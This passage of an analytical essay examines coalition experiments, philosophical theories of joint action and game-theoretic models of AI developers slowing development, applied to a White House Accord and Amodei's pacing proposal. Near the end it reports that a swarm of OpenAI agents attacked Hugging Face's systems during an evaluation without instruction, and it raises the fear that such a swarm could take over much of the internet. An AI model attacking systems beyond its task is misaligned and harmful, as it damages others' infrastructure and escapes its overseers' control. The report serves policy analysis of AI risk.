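Halving the requirement did not attract more members, although theory predicted that it would. Letting members set the level attracted more, but larger coalitions tended to settle for less demanding terms. The later journal version, *Participation and Commitment in Voluntary Coalitions to Provide Public Goods* (Dannenberg, Lange and Sturm, 2014), described this as a trade-off between participation and commitment. *Coalition Formation and Voting In Public Goods Games* (2012) compared unanimity with majority voting inside such coalitions. The voting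 rule affected the depth and breadth of cooperation but made no significant difference to overall welfare.

All the players in the 2010 experiment were equal. *The impact of burden sharing rules* (Kesternich, Lange and Sturm, 2014) reports an experiment with unequal players, in which 336 students played in groups of four. Each player had 20 tokens per round. For every token that anyone in the group contributed, two players earned 0.7 each and the other two only 0.3 each. The table gives average profits per round over the last five rounds.

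| Rule | Low-benefit players | High-benefit players |
|---|---|---|
| No rule | 22.7 | 25.1 |
| Same minimum for all (players propose an individual amount) | 21.9 | 30.9 |
| Same minimum for all (players propose a group total) | 22.1 | 32.1 |
| Separate minimum for each type | 24.5 | 29.1 |
| Shares designed to equalise profits | 28.5 | 31.3 |

When everyone faced the same minimum, only the high-benefit players gained. The low-benefit players did slightly worse than with no rule, though the difference was not statistically significant. They gained only when the rule treated the two types differently.

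The last rule worked best. It assigned each high-benefit player 45 percent of the agreed total and each low-benefit player 5 percent, until the high-benefit players ran out of tokens. The low-benefit players earned much more than they did under the equal minimums, and the high-benefit players earned about the same. This was partly because both types proposed higher totals when the shares were different. The group's larger contributions made up for the heavier burden on the high-benefit players.

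Inequality in wealth also matters. In *On the performance of rule-based contribution schemes under endowment heterogeneity* (Kesternich, Lange and Sturm, 2017), the minimum rules brought smaller gains when players received unequal starting amounts at random. When players had earned their starting amounts through effort, the rules did much better than having no rule, largely because voluntary contributions fell so low without one. The players seemed to judge a fair share partly by how the others had got their money.

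These results are a reason for caution about safety commitments that place identical duties on every developer, since smaller companies may bear a heavier burden and benefit less. Obligations that rise with a company's size or the capability of its models might lead all developers, including the largest, to contribute more.

However, the experiments leave out two important features of real agreements. The computer enforced the minimum, so nobody could promise 30 and give 5, and nobody could set up a rival project that made the original one worthless. The most reluctant player therefore decided how much the others had to contribute. If a stronger player could have gone ahead alone, the reluctant player's low proposal might have mattered very little.

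## Whether a dominated agreement counts as joint action

In the bargaining example, B and C accepted terms that A had largely fixed. All three agreed, but that doesn't settle whether they then acted together or merely did similar things. The difference affects what they owe each other. B may need the others' consent to leave a commitment the three made together, but it can usually drop a pledge it made on its own without wronging A or C.

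An onlooker may be unable to tell people who are acting together from people who are only acting alike. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Shared Agency* discusses John Searle's example of people scattered around a park who run to the same shelter when it starts to rain. Dancers in an outdoor ballet could make exactly the same movements. Searle held that each dancer has a "we-intention", an intention of the form "we are doing this", and that the people escaping the rain do not.

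Game theory doesn't capture the difference either. Bratman (2008), in *Modest Sociality and the Distinctiveness of Intention*, adds a stranger to an example from Gilbert's *Walking Together* (1990). Two friends walk down Fifth Avenue, and the stranger happens to walk beside them. All three keep a similar pace and avoid bumping into each other. Each does what is best given what the others are doing, and all of them know this, so they are in a Nash equilibrium. But only the friends are walking together. Six AI companies could likewise all hire outside auditors, because each expects the others to and would look bad without one, and still not be acting jointly.

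### Bratman's shared intentions

Michael Bratman starts from what an intention does for one person. Someone who plans to visit her sister in Boston has to work out how to get there, can't also buy a ticket to Paris for the same day, and shouldn't reopen the question without new information. A shared intention should similarly coordinate what several people do and plan, and give them a framework for bargaining over the details.

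Bratman (2022), in *A Planning Theory of Acting Together*, builds such an intention for two people travelling to Boston from five parts:

1. Each intends that the two of them travel to Boston.
2. Each intends that this come about partly through the other's intention. Their intentions interlock, which rules out throwing the other person into the trunk of the car.
3. Each intends that they get there by plans that mesh, meaning that both sets of plans can be carried out together, and by responding to each other along the way.
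4. Each will keep the intention, other things equal, if and only if the other does.
5. All of this is out in the open between them.

A dominant party is most likely to violate the third part. *Massively Shared Agency* (Shapiro 2011) describes two people cooking dinner together. One plans to deglaze the pan with water, and the other secretly replaces the water with wine. Both intend to cook and both contribute, but their plans don't mesh. A leading developer would do something similar if it let others sign a safety standard while planning to fill the technical annex with terms they would reject.

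David Velleman objected that nobody can have the intention in the first part, because intending something means settling that it will happen, and one traveller can't settle what the other will do. Bratman's answer relies on the fourth part. When each traveller knows that the other will go if she goes, each can settle the matter by making up her own mind, and the other still chooses freely.

This answer works less well as groups grow. Shapiro imagines three friends who will each help to throw a party as long as at least one other friend helps. No one's help is essential, so no one can settle whether there will be a party. The White House Accord may have had the same structure, since the administration might have gone ahead with five companies. Bratman could reply that five signatories would have had a different shared intention from six. Shapiro allows that this reply might work for small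 groups, though not for organisations whose members don't know who the others are. The six companies knew who the others were, so it might work for them.

Bratman's conditions rule out coercion that bypasses the victim's will, as when one traveller forces the other into a car trunk. A person who gets into the car because of a threat still intends to go, and the two travellers' plans may mesh. Bratman therefore finds it plausible that an activity can be shared even when one person has coerced the other into it. But he denies that the victim then necessarily owes it to the coercer to continue. A coercer who claims such an obligation may be making what Bernard Williams called a "bluff", because the claim needs the support of a moral principle and there may be none.

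Salomone-Sehr argues in *Cooperation* that coercion and exploitation are compatible with shared intentions but not with cooperation. If that is right, the parties to a dominated agreement can act together without cooperating, although press releases about AI agreements generally claim cooperation.

### Gilbert's joint commitments

Margaret Gilbert puts obligation at the centre. Suppose that Mike and Jane agree that he will walk Fido at three and she will feed him at five. Philosophers usually treat this as an exchange of promises. Gilbert (1993), in *Agreements, Coercion, and Obligation*, gives two reasons why it isn't:

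- If Mike promises first, he has an obligation before Jane has one. In an ordinary agreement, both obligations begin at the same moment.
- If Mike breaks his promise, Jane's promise still stands and she still has to feed the dog. In an ordinary agreement, her obligation depends on his.

Gilbert's alternative is that Mike and Jane have made a joint decision. Each openly expresses willingness to accept, together with the other, that Mike is to walk Fido and Jane is to feed him. Once both have done so, they have a joint commitment. Gilbert compares the commitment to a string that two people hold taut between them, since neither can keep it taut alone.

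The parties to a joint commitment can cancel it only if they all agree. By contrast, if Jane decides by herself to have lunch in the cafeteria, she can change her mind whenever she likes. One party can still break a joint commitment, but doing so is a violation. *A Simple Theory of Acting Together* (Gilbert, 2022) still treats the need for the others' agreement to leave early as a basic feature of acting together.

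Many philosophers hold that an agreement made under threat is not an agreement, often on the grounds that agreements are voluntary by definition. Gilbert answers with two versions of a story about Betty, who doesn't want to buy a certain house. If a trickster gets her signature by pretending to want an autograph, she has not agreed to buy the house, because she never decided to sign a purchase agreement. If he instead holds a gun to her head, she may well decide to sign, even though she hates having to do it.

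Another argument is that coerced agreements are impossible, because agreements always create moral obligations and coerced ones can't. Gilbert thinks this confuses two kinds of obligation. A moral obligation can disappear when circumstances change. If Sally sees a child fall and break an arm, she ought to help at once. But if someone nearby then has a heart attack, she ought to help that person instead, and she doesn't violate any duty to the child by doing so. An obligation from an agreement doesn't disappear this way. Someone who misses a party to save a life was right to miss it, but still broke the agreement to attend.

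On Gilbert's view, Ben acquires an obligation when he agrees to marry Emily while her father points a shotgun at him. But that obligation is one consideration among several. Ben may have excellent reasons to run away, and the father may have no moral right to the wedding and no grounds to complain if Ben runs.

Bratman's main objection is that people can act together without owing each other anything. Two admirers of Ayn Rand can sing a duet after each announces that neither has any obligation to the other. The members of a string quartet can coordinate well because each intends that they play the piece together, whatever they owe each other. In his reply to Gilbert's lecture, *Two Faces of Our Idea of Acting Together*, Bratman therefore rejects the idea that acting together rests on a basic, unanalysed joint commitment with obligations built into it.

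Gilbert can answer that by "obligation" she means a reason for acting that a person can't create or remove by her own will alone, not a moral obligation. Even the most trivial agreement seems to provide such a reason. This reading makes her claim easier to accept but less important, because the reason could be very weak.

Gilbert thinks a coerced agreement has practical force. She suggests that people coerce agreements, and not only actions, because those who have agreed feel some pull to comply. Eric Chwang, in the essay collection *Promises and Agreements*, argues that coercing a promise is a much less reliable way to get something done than coercing the act itself or obtaining the promise without coercion. A dominant developer that pressures its rivals into signing should therefore not expect their signatures alone to secure much compliance.

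### What a weaker member owes

A case that Gilbert takes from the philosopher A. John Simmons is a closer model for agreements among AI developers than an agreement made at gunpoint. In it, people accept burdensome duties of citizenship because their only alternative is to emigrate. Simmons grants that this may not be coercion, but he considers such terms unconscionable and concludes that the people haven't really agreed. A small developer that must accept its rivals' standard or leave the market is in much the same position, especially if the rivals used go-it-alone power to remove its earlier alternatives.

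Suppose developer B signs a standard under these conditions. A year later, it finds customers who don't care about the standard, and it wants to leave.

On Gilbert's view, B made a joint commitment with A and C, so it needs the agreement of both to leave. Leaving without it breaks the commitment, though perhaps justifiably. On Bratman's view, B had reason not to abandon its plan on a whim, but the new customers are a good reason to reconsider. Whether B owes the others anything is a separate moral question, and Bratman recognises duties that come from giving assurances or deliberately getting others to rely on you. C could have a strong claim, since it was as weak as B and may have spent money on the standard because B promised to stay. A's claim is much weaker, since A created the pressure that made B sign.

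Neither Bratman nor Gilbert thinks that unequal power alone stops people from acting together. They disagree mainly about whether obligation is part of acting together or just often accompanies it. For AI agreements, Bratman's account seems better on what members owe, because it can treat A and C differently. Gilbert's is more useful for reading an agreement's text, because she identifies a feature one can look for, which is whether a member can leave by changing its own mind.

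### Following a plan without sharing its aim

Both accounts assume that the parties care, at least a little, about doing the thing together. Shapiro argues that this assumption excludes most large organisations. In his example, a homeowner, Abel, offers Baker and Charlie 1,000 dollars each to do as he says. He tells Baker to scrape off the old paint and Charlie to apply the new. Halfway through, Charlie says he is quitting, and Baker replies that he doesn't mind, since he will get his money anyway. Baker evidently never intended that the two of them paint the house. Yet if Charlie changes his mind and finishes the job, the two have painted it together.

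Bratman can fairly reply that his conditions are sufficient for acting together, not necessary, so the painters may have acted together in some other way. But then failing to meet his conditions doesn't show that a group failed to act together, and people asking whether a dominated agreement was joint often need to know whether the group failed.

According to Shapiro, the painters share a plan. Somebody designed the plan, at least in part, so that they could paint the house by following it, and each painter accepts it. Accepting the plan means doing one's own part and letting the others do theirs. The participants must also settle conflicts peacefully and openly, and all of this must be common knowledge. In a large group, it is enough if most members accept the plan.

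For Shapiro, people who follow the same rule share a plan only if someone designed it so that they could perform one activity. Dancers in a chorus line who take off their hats together meet this condition, but men who take off their hats in church do not. Participants must also be able to find out what the plan requires of them and of those they deal with. Smaller laboratories that couldn't see the administration's private rulebook in August 2026 therefore could not have shared it as a plan in this sense.

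Shapiro also allows for authority. A group of friends sailing to Nova Scotia might choose a captain because on their last trip they coordinated badly in storms and lost time deciding whether to stop in Maine. The captain needs everyone's plans to mesh as much as the crew does, but she can make them mesh by giving orders. She has authority over the crew if she intends them to adopt her orders as part of their own plans, they intend to do so, and everyone knows it.

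A dominant company can largely fix the terms of an agreement during negotiations, but the others haven't thereby agreed to follow its orders. It may get everything it wants in the text and still have no say in how the others carry it out. The US administration is a better candidate for captain than any developer, although the companies haven't publicly agreed to follow its instructions either.

Christopher Kutz, in *Complicity* (2000), takes a position between Bratman and Shapiro. He requires only that each person have a participatory intention, an intention to do one's own part in something the group does. An employee can have one without caring whether the company succeeds. Shapiro objects that even this condition is too strong, because Baker intends to scrape and get paid, not to contribute to a painted house. A defender of Kutz could reply that Baker knowingly does his scraping as the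 first stage of Charlie's job, which may be all that "doing his part" means. The dispute is partly about how to describe Baker's state of mind, and it would be hard to resolve in the case of a company with thousands of employees.

### When the group itself is an agent

Two people can walk together without forming a new agent. Christian List and Philip Pettit argue in *Group Agency* (2011) that to be an agent in its own right, a group needs views about the world, goals, and the ability to act on both in a reasonably consistent way. Companies and courts can meet this standard, but a crowd can't.

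The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Intentionality* sets out the obvious objection that groups can't have beliefs or intentions because they have no minds or brains. List and Pettit reply that a state counts as a belief because of how it guides action, and that a group's procedures can guide action in the same way. They also argue that a group's views can't always be a simple tally of its members' views.

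Suppose a standards body with three members has a rule to block any model that is dangerous and has inadequate safeguards. The members judge one model as follows.

| | Is the model dangerous? | Are its safeguards inadequate? | Should the body block it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Member B | Yes | No | No |
| Member C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The majority's answers are inconsistent even though each member's are consistent. List and Pettit proved in 2002 that, on logically connected questions like these, no rule can accept every combination of consistent views, treat all members equally, treat all the questions alike and always produce complete and consistent answers.

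The body could vote only on the first two questions and let those answers determine the third. It would then block the model even though two of its three members opposed this. List and Pettit therefore think such a decision belongs to the group and is not just the sum of what its members want.

Under a consensus rule, the body avoids the contradiction only by reaching no view, since its members don't all agree on any of the three questions. The developer then releases the model unless the rules say otherwise. Letting A decide everything would also produce consistent answers, but they would be A's answers. A body whose dominant party always prevails is therefore a group agent in only a thin sense.

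The six signatories of the Accord are not a group agent on this account because they have no procedure for forming views as a group. The Frontier Model Forum, which has an operating board and membership fees, is a better candidate. The planned Standards Authority could become a group agent if it could reach and act on judgments that a founder disliked.

### A test with three model cases

These theories suggest three questions to put to any agreement:

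1. If one company stopped, would this change what the others had undertaken to do?
2. Does a company need the others' consent to withdraw?
3. Do the companies have to fit their plans to one another, or to a common plan that they have accepted?

The answers separate the following cases, all of which could produce the same signed text.

| Case | Bratman | Gilbert | Shapiro |
|---|---|---|---|
| A leader dictates and the rest comply | Joint if the rest intend the common result and the plans mesh | Joint if all openly accept the terms together, even under pressure | Joint if the leader's plan is for the group and the others accept it |
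| A leader proposes and revises under objection | Joint | Joint, once all accept the final terms | Joint, once they accept and follow the plan |
| Each company adopts the same text separately | Not joint | Not joint | Not joint, unless someone designed the text as a plan for one activity |

The end of the Uruguay Round comes close to the top row. America and Europe fixed the terms, and the other governments accepted them to keep their market access. The result was still a joint commitment in Gilbert's sense, since the members accepted common rules and owed compliance to one another. Google's QUIC protocol, which other engineers reshaped, fits the middle row. The eight companies that signed the White House commitments in September 2023, when these were largely finished, are closest to the bottom row.

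Successive drafts can show whether a leader dictated an agreement or revised it, which the final text can't. The most useful evidence would be a change that a weaker member asked for and the leader had resisted, because a leader may make many small changes without giving up anything it wants.

The most important division in the table is between the bottom row and the other two. A very unequal agreement can still be joint, and equally strong companies can make unrelated pledges.

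### Parallel and joint duties in the Accord

Most of the Accord belongs in the bottom row. Each company has to put the four layers of controls in place for itself, but separate tasks don't rule out a joint agreement, since Mike and Jane had both. The test is whether the duties depend on each other, and nothing in the published terms makes Google's duty to hire an auditor depend on whether Meta hires one.

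The sentence that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely" supports the same reading. So does a report in Infosecurity Magazine that the signatories committed to the measures whether or not these become law. Each company seems to have made its promise to the President and the public, not to the other five. The companies made their promises simultaneously by signing at the same ceremony, but that is only one of the two features Gilbert looks for.

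For precautions that each company can usefully take alone, parallel duties have an advantage over a joint commitment because the duties survive a rival's breach. On Gilbert's 1993 account, a joint commitment that one party breaks no longer binds anyone. If the audit duties worked like that, one company that dismissed its auditor would release the other five. Pacing may be different, since a developer might be willing to slow down only if its rivals do too.

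The regular meetings are the main exception. No company can hold one alone, and the companies have to agree on when to meet, what to discuss and how much to reveal about their models. They would also work as a group on the meetings' stated purpose, which is to establish standards and best practices.

But the companies could hold the meetings and still end up with parallel duties. Each might describe its own practices, listen to the others and then write its own standard. The meetings would create a joint commitment if the companies adopted one standard and agreed that none could weaken it for itself without the others' consent. The outside audits could also become joint if the companies chose a common testing method and had to agree on any changes to it.

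The administration's role is unclear. Its officials met the signatories on 3 December 2026. If officials set the agenda and each company mainly answers to them, the arrangement resembles Abel and his painters. The companies could be carrying out one plan together, but it would be the administration's plan, and none of them would need to care whether the other five did their part. If the companies write the standards themselves and change them in response to each other's objections, they would come much closer to Bratman's shared intention, even if one of them had far more influence than the rest. The companies have not published a rule for adopting standards or for leaving the meetings, so outsiders can't yet tell which of these arrangements it will be.

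## When a leading developer gains from holding back

A developer that hires an outside auditor gets some benefit even if its rivals hire nobody, but one that cuts back its capability research may lose customers and investors and fall behind its rivals. It bears those losses alone. If the slowdown makes a catastrophe less likely, its rivals benefit too, even those that didn't slow down. So every developer may want the whole field to slow down and still have a reason not to go first.

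Dasdan (2025), in *The Tragedy of Productivity*, treats AI development as a social dilemma in which each developer does better by racing, whatever the others do, although all of them would be better off if all held back. Dasdan also wrote that voluntary pauses were not happening. Eleven months later Anthropic announced one, which raises the question of when a developer might hold back for its own reasons.

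### Olson's large member

The economist Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that one member of a group may gain so much from a common good that it will provide the good alone.

Suppose some safety research costs 10 units and would bring benefits of 12 to A, the largest developer, and 4 each to B and C. Neither B nor C would fund the research alone, but A would gain 2 even if it paid the full cost. B and C would then pay nothing and gain 4 each, twice A's net gain. Olson called this the exploitation of the great by the small. He and Richard Zeckhauser later found the same pattern in NATO, whose larger members tended to spend a bigger share of their national income on defence.

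In Olson's account, A can only pay or refuse to pay. The political scientist Duncan Snidal objected in 1985 that a state strong enough to supply a common good may also be strong enough to make others contribute. If A can charge B and C 3 units each, A pays only 4 and gains 8, while B and C gain 1 each. All three still do better than with no research, but A is now exploiting the two smaller parties.

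Between 1981 and 1985, Saudi Arabia cut its oil output by more than half to hold up the price for all of OPEC, while other members sold more than their quotas. Then it gave up and raised its output. The price collapsed in 1986, and by the end of that year the members had agreed on new quotas.

A leading AI developer could fund safety research alone, as Olson described, since published research stays useful even if rivals carry on as before. Restraint is harder to provide alone. If the leader stops and a rival continues, the rival eventually reaches the capabilities the leader held back from, and the danger returns. The leader can protect everyone only while its lead lasts, unless its restraint changes what the rival does.

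### Two firms and a safety threshold

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, worked out when two profit-maximising firms would slow down without a government making them. In their model, each firm chooses a development speed at every moment, from 0 (a pause) to 1 ("racing"). A firm's capability is the total of its past speeds.

A safety threshold, which represents the state of safety research or how well institutions have prepared, rises at a constant speed below 1. A disaster can strike only while at least one firm is above the threshold, and it would end both firms' profits for good. The hazard, meaning the rate at which disaster strikes, depends only on how far the more advanced firm is above the threshold. Until a disaster strikes, a firm's own progress raises its profits and its rival's progress lowers them by less, so both firms' profits grow if they advance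 together.

Under the racing strategy, both firms always go at full speed. The pacing strategy depends on who is ahead:

- The follower races until it draws level.
- The leader chooses the best time to stop and let the follower catch up. It may stop at once or race a little further first. If safety is too far behind, it never stops.
- Once the firms are level, they advance together at the speed of the safety threshold. If they are slightly above the threshold, they pause until safety catches up, but if they are far above it, waiting costs too much and they race.

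A leader that paces therefore gives up its lead in exchange for a rival that stops racing once the two are level. In one of the paper's examples, the leader starts exactly at the threshold with the follower a little behind. Racing is worth 0.345 times the leader's initial profit. Slowing until the follower catches up is worth only 0.340 if both then race. If both instead stay at the safe speed, the model's formulas give about 0.370. So the leader's decision depends on what it expects the follower to do after catching up.

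#### Three ranges of risk

Fudenberg and Koh looked for equilibria, where neither firm gains by changing only its own strategy, and found three ranges of hazard:

| Hazard | Is racing an equilibrium? | Is pacing an equilibrium? |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Yes | No |
| Intermediate | Yes | Yes |
| High | No | Yes |

A firm at the threshold can always do better by racing than by pacing forever when the hazard is low. A high hazard rules out permanent racing, because a leader then gains from staying briefly at the threshold, even against a rival that never slows down.

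An agreement could matter most in the intermediate range. Both firms would be better off if both paced, but neither can bring this about by slowing down on its own. If they convince each other that both will pace, they can move from the worse equilibrium to the better one, and neither then has a reason to leave it.

#### A worked case

Suppose the hazard above the threshold is constant and the safety threshold moves at half of top speed. Profits grow by 0.1 a year if both firms race, and the firms discount future profits at 0.15 a year. If they start level at the threshold, each firm's payoff, as a multiple of its current yearly profit, is:

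joint pacing = 1 ÷ (discount rate − safety speed × profit growth) = 1 ÷ (0.15 − 0.05) = 10

joint racing = 1 ÷ (discount rate − profit growth + hazard) = 1 ÷ (0.05 + hazard)

At a hazard of 0.06 a year, joint racing is worth 9.1, so both firms prefer to pace. At 0.04 it is worth 11.1, and both prefer to race. A hazard of 0.04 still means roughly a one in three chance of disaster within ten years, which the firms accept because they count only their own lost profits. Even a perfectly enforceable pacing agreement would not help here, since neither firm would want to sign it.

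These figures compare only joint outcomes. Whether pacing is an equilibrium at 0.06 also depends on what a firm gets by breaking away. Suppose a firm's own progress raises its profits at a rate of 0.2 and its rival's progress lowers them at a rate of 0.1. If one firm raced and the other kept pacing forever, the racer would get 16.7, more than the 10 from joint pacing. Pacing is still an equilibrium in the model because the rival immediately notices and starts racing too, which leaves the firm that broke away with 9.1.

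With the same numbers, the intermediate range runs from 0.05 to 0.10, so racing is also an equilibrium at 0.06. The two firms could keep racing and get 9.1 each, even though they could each get 10.

Faster safety progress makes restraint more attractive. If the threshold moved at a rate of 0.8 instead of 0.5, joint pacing would be worth 14.3, and both firms would prefer it even at a hazard of 0.04. A large developer that paid for safety research on its own, as in Olson's theory, might therefore make its rivals more willing to slow down.

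#### Hidden capabilities

AI companies use new models internally before releasing them, so a rival may not know how advanced those models are. Fudenberg and Koh represent this with a fixed delay between developing a capability and deploying it, and the rival first sees the capability when it is deployed. A firm that secretly starts racing builds up a lead during the delay. Its rival can respond by racing too but can never close the gap, because both firms have the same top speed.

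The longer the delay, the more tempting it is to cheat. In the worked case, with a hazard of 0.06, pacing is possible only if the delay is at most about 2.1 years. At a hazard of 0.051, where the gain from pacing is smaller, the limit falls to about ten weeks. When the hazard is in the high range, fear of disaster is enough to sustain pacing whatever the delay.

Fudenberg and Koh suggest that embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company with access like an employee's, could shorten the delay. This would work only if rivals learned what the evaluators found. The Accord's auditors report to the company's own board, so a rival wouldn't learn from this reporting that the company has sped up.

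### What one laboratory's restraint achieves

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) numerically models a race between three identical laboratories during what Gan calls the takeoff period, which starts when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each laboratory chooses a constant share of its computing power to devote to capability research. It uses 5 percent for safety research and the rest to serve customers.

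When the three laboratories race, each puts 50 percent into capability research, and they finish in 18 months with a 75 percent probability of catastrophe. Gan compares this with a common rule that sets the research share at the level best for all three together. Under this rule, they finish in 69 months and the probability falls to 6 percent.

The common rule cuts the research share to 0.06 percent, so almost all capability research stops and the remaining progress relies on the growing supply of chips. If the rule could delay the finish by at most 12 months, the best share would be 7.7 percent and the probability of catastrophe would still be 47 percent.

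#### The contest and the shared hazard

Laboratories move faster when racing than under the common rule for two reasons. First, they compete for a commercial prize, and arriving early improves their odds of winning it. A laboratory one year ahead of two level rivals has a 55 percent chance of winning, compared with one third if all three are level. Second, each laboratory counts only a third of the danger its research creates, because the other two bear the rest.

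Gan measures both forces by how much an extra month of delay must reduce the total hazard before a laboratory will accept it. Under the common rule, the reduction must be 0.25 percentage points, which only compensates for later profits. A racing laboratory needs 8.3 points: 0.25 for later profits, 0.5 because it ignores the danger to the others, and 7.5 because of the contest.

| Forces at work | Research share | Probability of catastrophe |
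|---|---|---|
| Contest and shared hazard (racing) | 50% | 75% |
| Contest only | 3.1% | 33% |
| Shared hazard only | 0.33% | 12% |
| Neither (common rule) | 0.06% | 6% |

Either force alone produces much less racing than the two together. Because they reinforce each other, the share of the extra risk that the contest explains depends on which force is removed first. The share is 91 percent if the contest is removed first and 39 percent if it is removed second, so it is too simple to say that the contest causes most of the danger in the model.

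#### One laboratory slows down

Gan then holds one laboratory to a lower research share and lets the other two respond. In the last column, 100 percent would mean that limiting one laboratory reduced the risk as much as holding all three to that lower share.

| Share at the restrained laboratory | Share at each rival | Risk if one is restrained | Risk if all are restrained | Part of the common rule's gain |
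|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% | 27% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% | 28% |
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% | 30% |

One laboratory's restraint helps, and in these cases the rivals slow down slightly too, but the restrained laboratory gets little of the benefit. Gan's formulas imply that a laboratory at 0.06 percent finishes about four years after its rivals and has roughly a 1 percent chance of winning the prize. Its expected payoff falls by about a fifth, while each rival's roughly doubles. At 10 percent, the restrained laboratory roughly breaks even and each rival gains around 40 percent. This resembles Olson's exploitation of the great by the small, except that the laboratory making the sacrifice is no larger than the others.

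#### Why the Accord does not slow this race

Gan applies the model to the White House Accord and concludes that it would not slow the race. The Accord leaves each company free to choose its research share, so the reward for speed stays the same.

Audits might lead laboratories to do more safety work. If every laboratory used 25 percent of its computing power for safety instead of 5 percent, the risk in a race would fall from 75 to 54 percent. Part of the gain would be lost because the laboratories would respond to the lower danger by raising their research share to 75 percent. Under a common rule, with the same share used for safety, the risk would be about 4 percent.

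The conclusion about speed follows almost directly from the setup of Gan's model, which has no auditor or board committee that can stop a training run. If the Accord's controls led a company to hold back a dangerous AI system, Gan's model would not capture that effect. Gan is right that the Accord's text contains no speed limit, but that alone does not determine how the six companies will behave.

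Gan also concludes that a voluntary pledge on speed would fail, because each laboratory would gain by breaking it. In his model, laboratories choose one research share for the whole period and cannot react to a rival that cheats. Firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model can react at any time, so they can sometimes keep a pacing agreement without enforcement. The disagreement is mostly about how quickly real developers would detect a rival's acceleration and respond.

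A more surprising result is that all three laboratories would slow to the coordinated pace if each published all its capability findings immediately, because none could then get ahead. Gan notes that in practice laboratories publish late and keep some research private, and that foreign rivals could also read what they publish.

#### Assumptions behind the numbers

The figures describe a scenario and are not forecasts. Gan took the 18 months and the 75 percent from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, along with its judgment that a strict safety regime would cut the risk to 40 percent. He assumed that computing power doubles every six months, that the prize makes up half of the industry's final value, and that racing laboratories put half their computing power into research. He then calculated how strongly the contest must reward speed for them to choose that share.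 That laboratories would race this hard is therefore an assumption of the model rather than a finding.

For some inputs, no strength of contest makes 50 percent an equilibrium. This happens in four cases:

- The takeoff period at full speed is shorter than about 13 months.
- The probability of catastrophe at full speed is below about 11.8 percent.
- The safety regime leaves a risk above about 49 percent.
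- More than about 79 percent of the hazard comes from having a capable model in use, not from training a stronger one.

The first two matter most, because serious forecasts fall in those ranges. The AI Futures Project's median forecasts for the period range from 9 to 18 months. Surveys of AI researchers give median risks of 5 to 10 percent. These surveys don't assume a full-speed takeoff, so their estimates should be lower than Gan's figure.

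The race can persist even when the calibration fails. If the contest keeps its original strength and takeoff lasts 9 or 12 months, the laboratories put the maximum, 95 percent, into research. The overall direction is therefore more robust than the figures of 18 and 69 months. When Gan lowers the full-speed risk to 25 percent, the common rule still reduces risk, but by only 21 percentage points instead of 69.

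In the model, the laboratories also earn nothing from customers during the takeoff period. In practice, a developer that moves chips from research to serving paying customers earns income, so it may lose less by slowing down than the model implies.

### When the lead is permanent

Neither model represents lasting dominance. In Fudenberg and Koh's main model, the two firms have the same top speed and profit formula, and a lead is only a head start. The lead stays the same size if both firms race, but the leader cannot pause without letting the follower catch up. In Gan's model, the laboratories are identical, and one gets ahead only by choosing to put more into research.

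One of Fudenberg and Koh's extensions lets the firms' profits differ. Permanent pacing is then possible only if each firm prefers it to permanent racing, so it depends on the firm that gains least from pacing. The extension still assumes that the firms start level and have the same top speed.

A developer with twice its rivals' computing power could pause, let them catch up and then pull ahead again, so it would lose less by holding back than these models imply. Its threat to resume racing would also be a stronger deterrent. But if its rivals could never catch up, it would gain little from their promise to stop once they did. It is hard to know which effect would be larger without a model that gives one firm a higher maximum speed of development.

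Gan's formulas cover the extreme case of a single laboratory. It has no rival to lose the prize to and bears all of the hazard, so it would choose the same slow pace as the common rule. With two laboratories, the race takes 28 months instead of 18 and the risk is 53 percent. These results fit Olson's argument that a party with more of the total stake has more reason to protect it. But they aren't a good argument for monopoly, because a monopolist would still ignore everyone else's losses.

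Real AI development lies somewhere between these cases, with a few strong developers and many weaker ones. Neither model allows a leader to act on its rivals directly, for example by buying up chips or promoting a standard that customers then demand. So they cannot show whether a dominant developer would bear the burden of restraint, as Olson expected, or make the others bear it. The bargaining example showed how such power changes the terms of an agreement, but not whether the dominant party would want a slower pace.

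### Amodei's proposal and his rivals' answers

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had become much better since about the summer at helping to build the next generation of AI. The second was that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the systems of the AI platform Hugging Face during an evaluation without being told to. Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over much of the internet.

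He thought a slowdown would have achieved little in 2023, because the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. Current models are good research subjects, so an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if developers used it for safety work. He proposed three steps:

1. Each frontier developer takes in embedded evaluators permanently. They check whether the company follows its safety practices, report incidents and help assess how it trains its models.
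2. Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law makes this difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic committed itself to the first step alone. The Indian Express article *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reported that Amodei expected laws to take time, so he wanted companies to start setting voluntary standards in parallel.

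He also argued that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". This is true if everyone slows down equally, because the ranking stays the same, but a weaker company might object for that very reason. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, by contrast, the leader lets the follower catch up before both settle at the safe speed. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) pointed out that Amodei's company was winning the race at the time and questioned whether the industry should police itself at all.

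#### What the rivals agreed to

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed that the industry needed to pace the frontier and promised to adopt embedded evaluators too. Elon Musk of xAI wrote "Dario is right." Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind thought the direction was right but the details needed work (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026, *Who Can Say No?*).

These replies are much weaker than an agreement to slow down. Altman accepted the step that lets outsiders check a company's conduct, which is useful but doesn't limit the pace of development. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reported that Musk later said research was unlikely to slow, although companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. Withholding a dangerous model can prevent its misuse. But if companies keep improving unreleased models, they lengthen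 the delay that, in Fudenberg and Koh's model, makes pacing harder to sustain.

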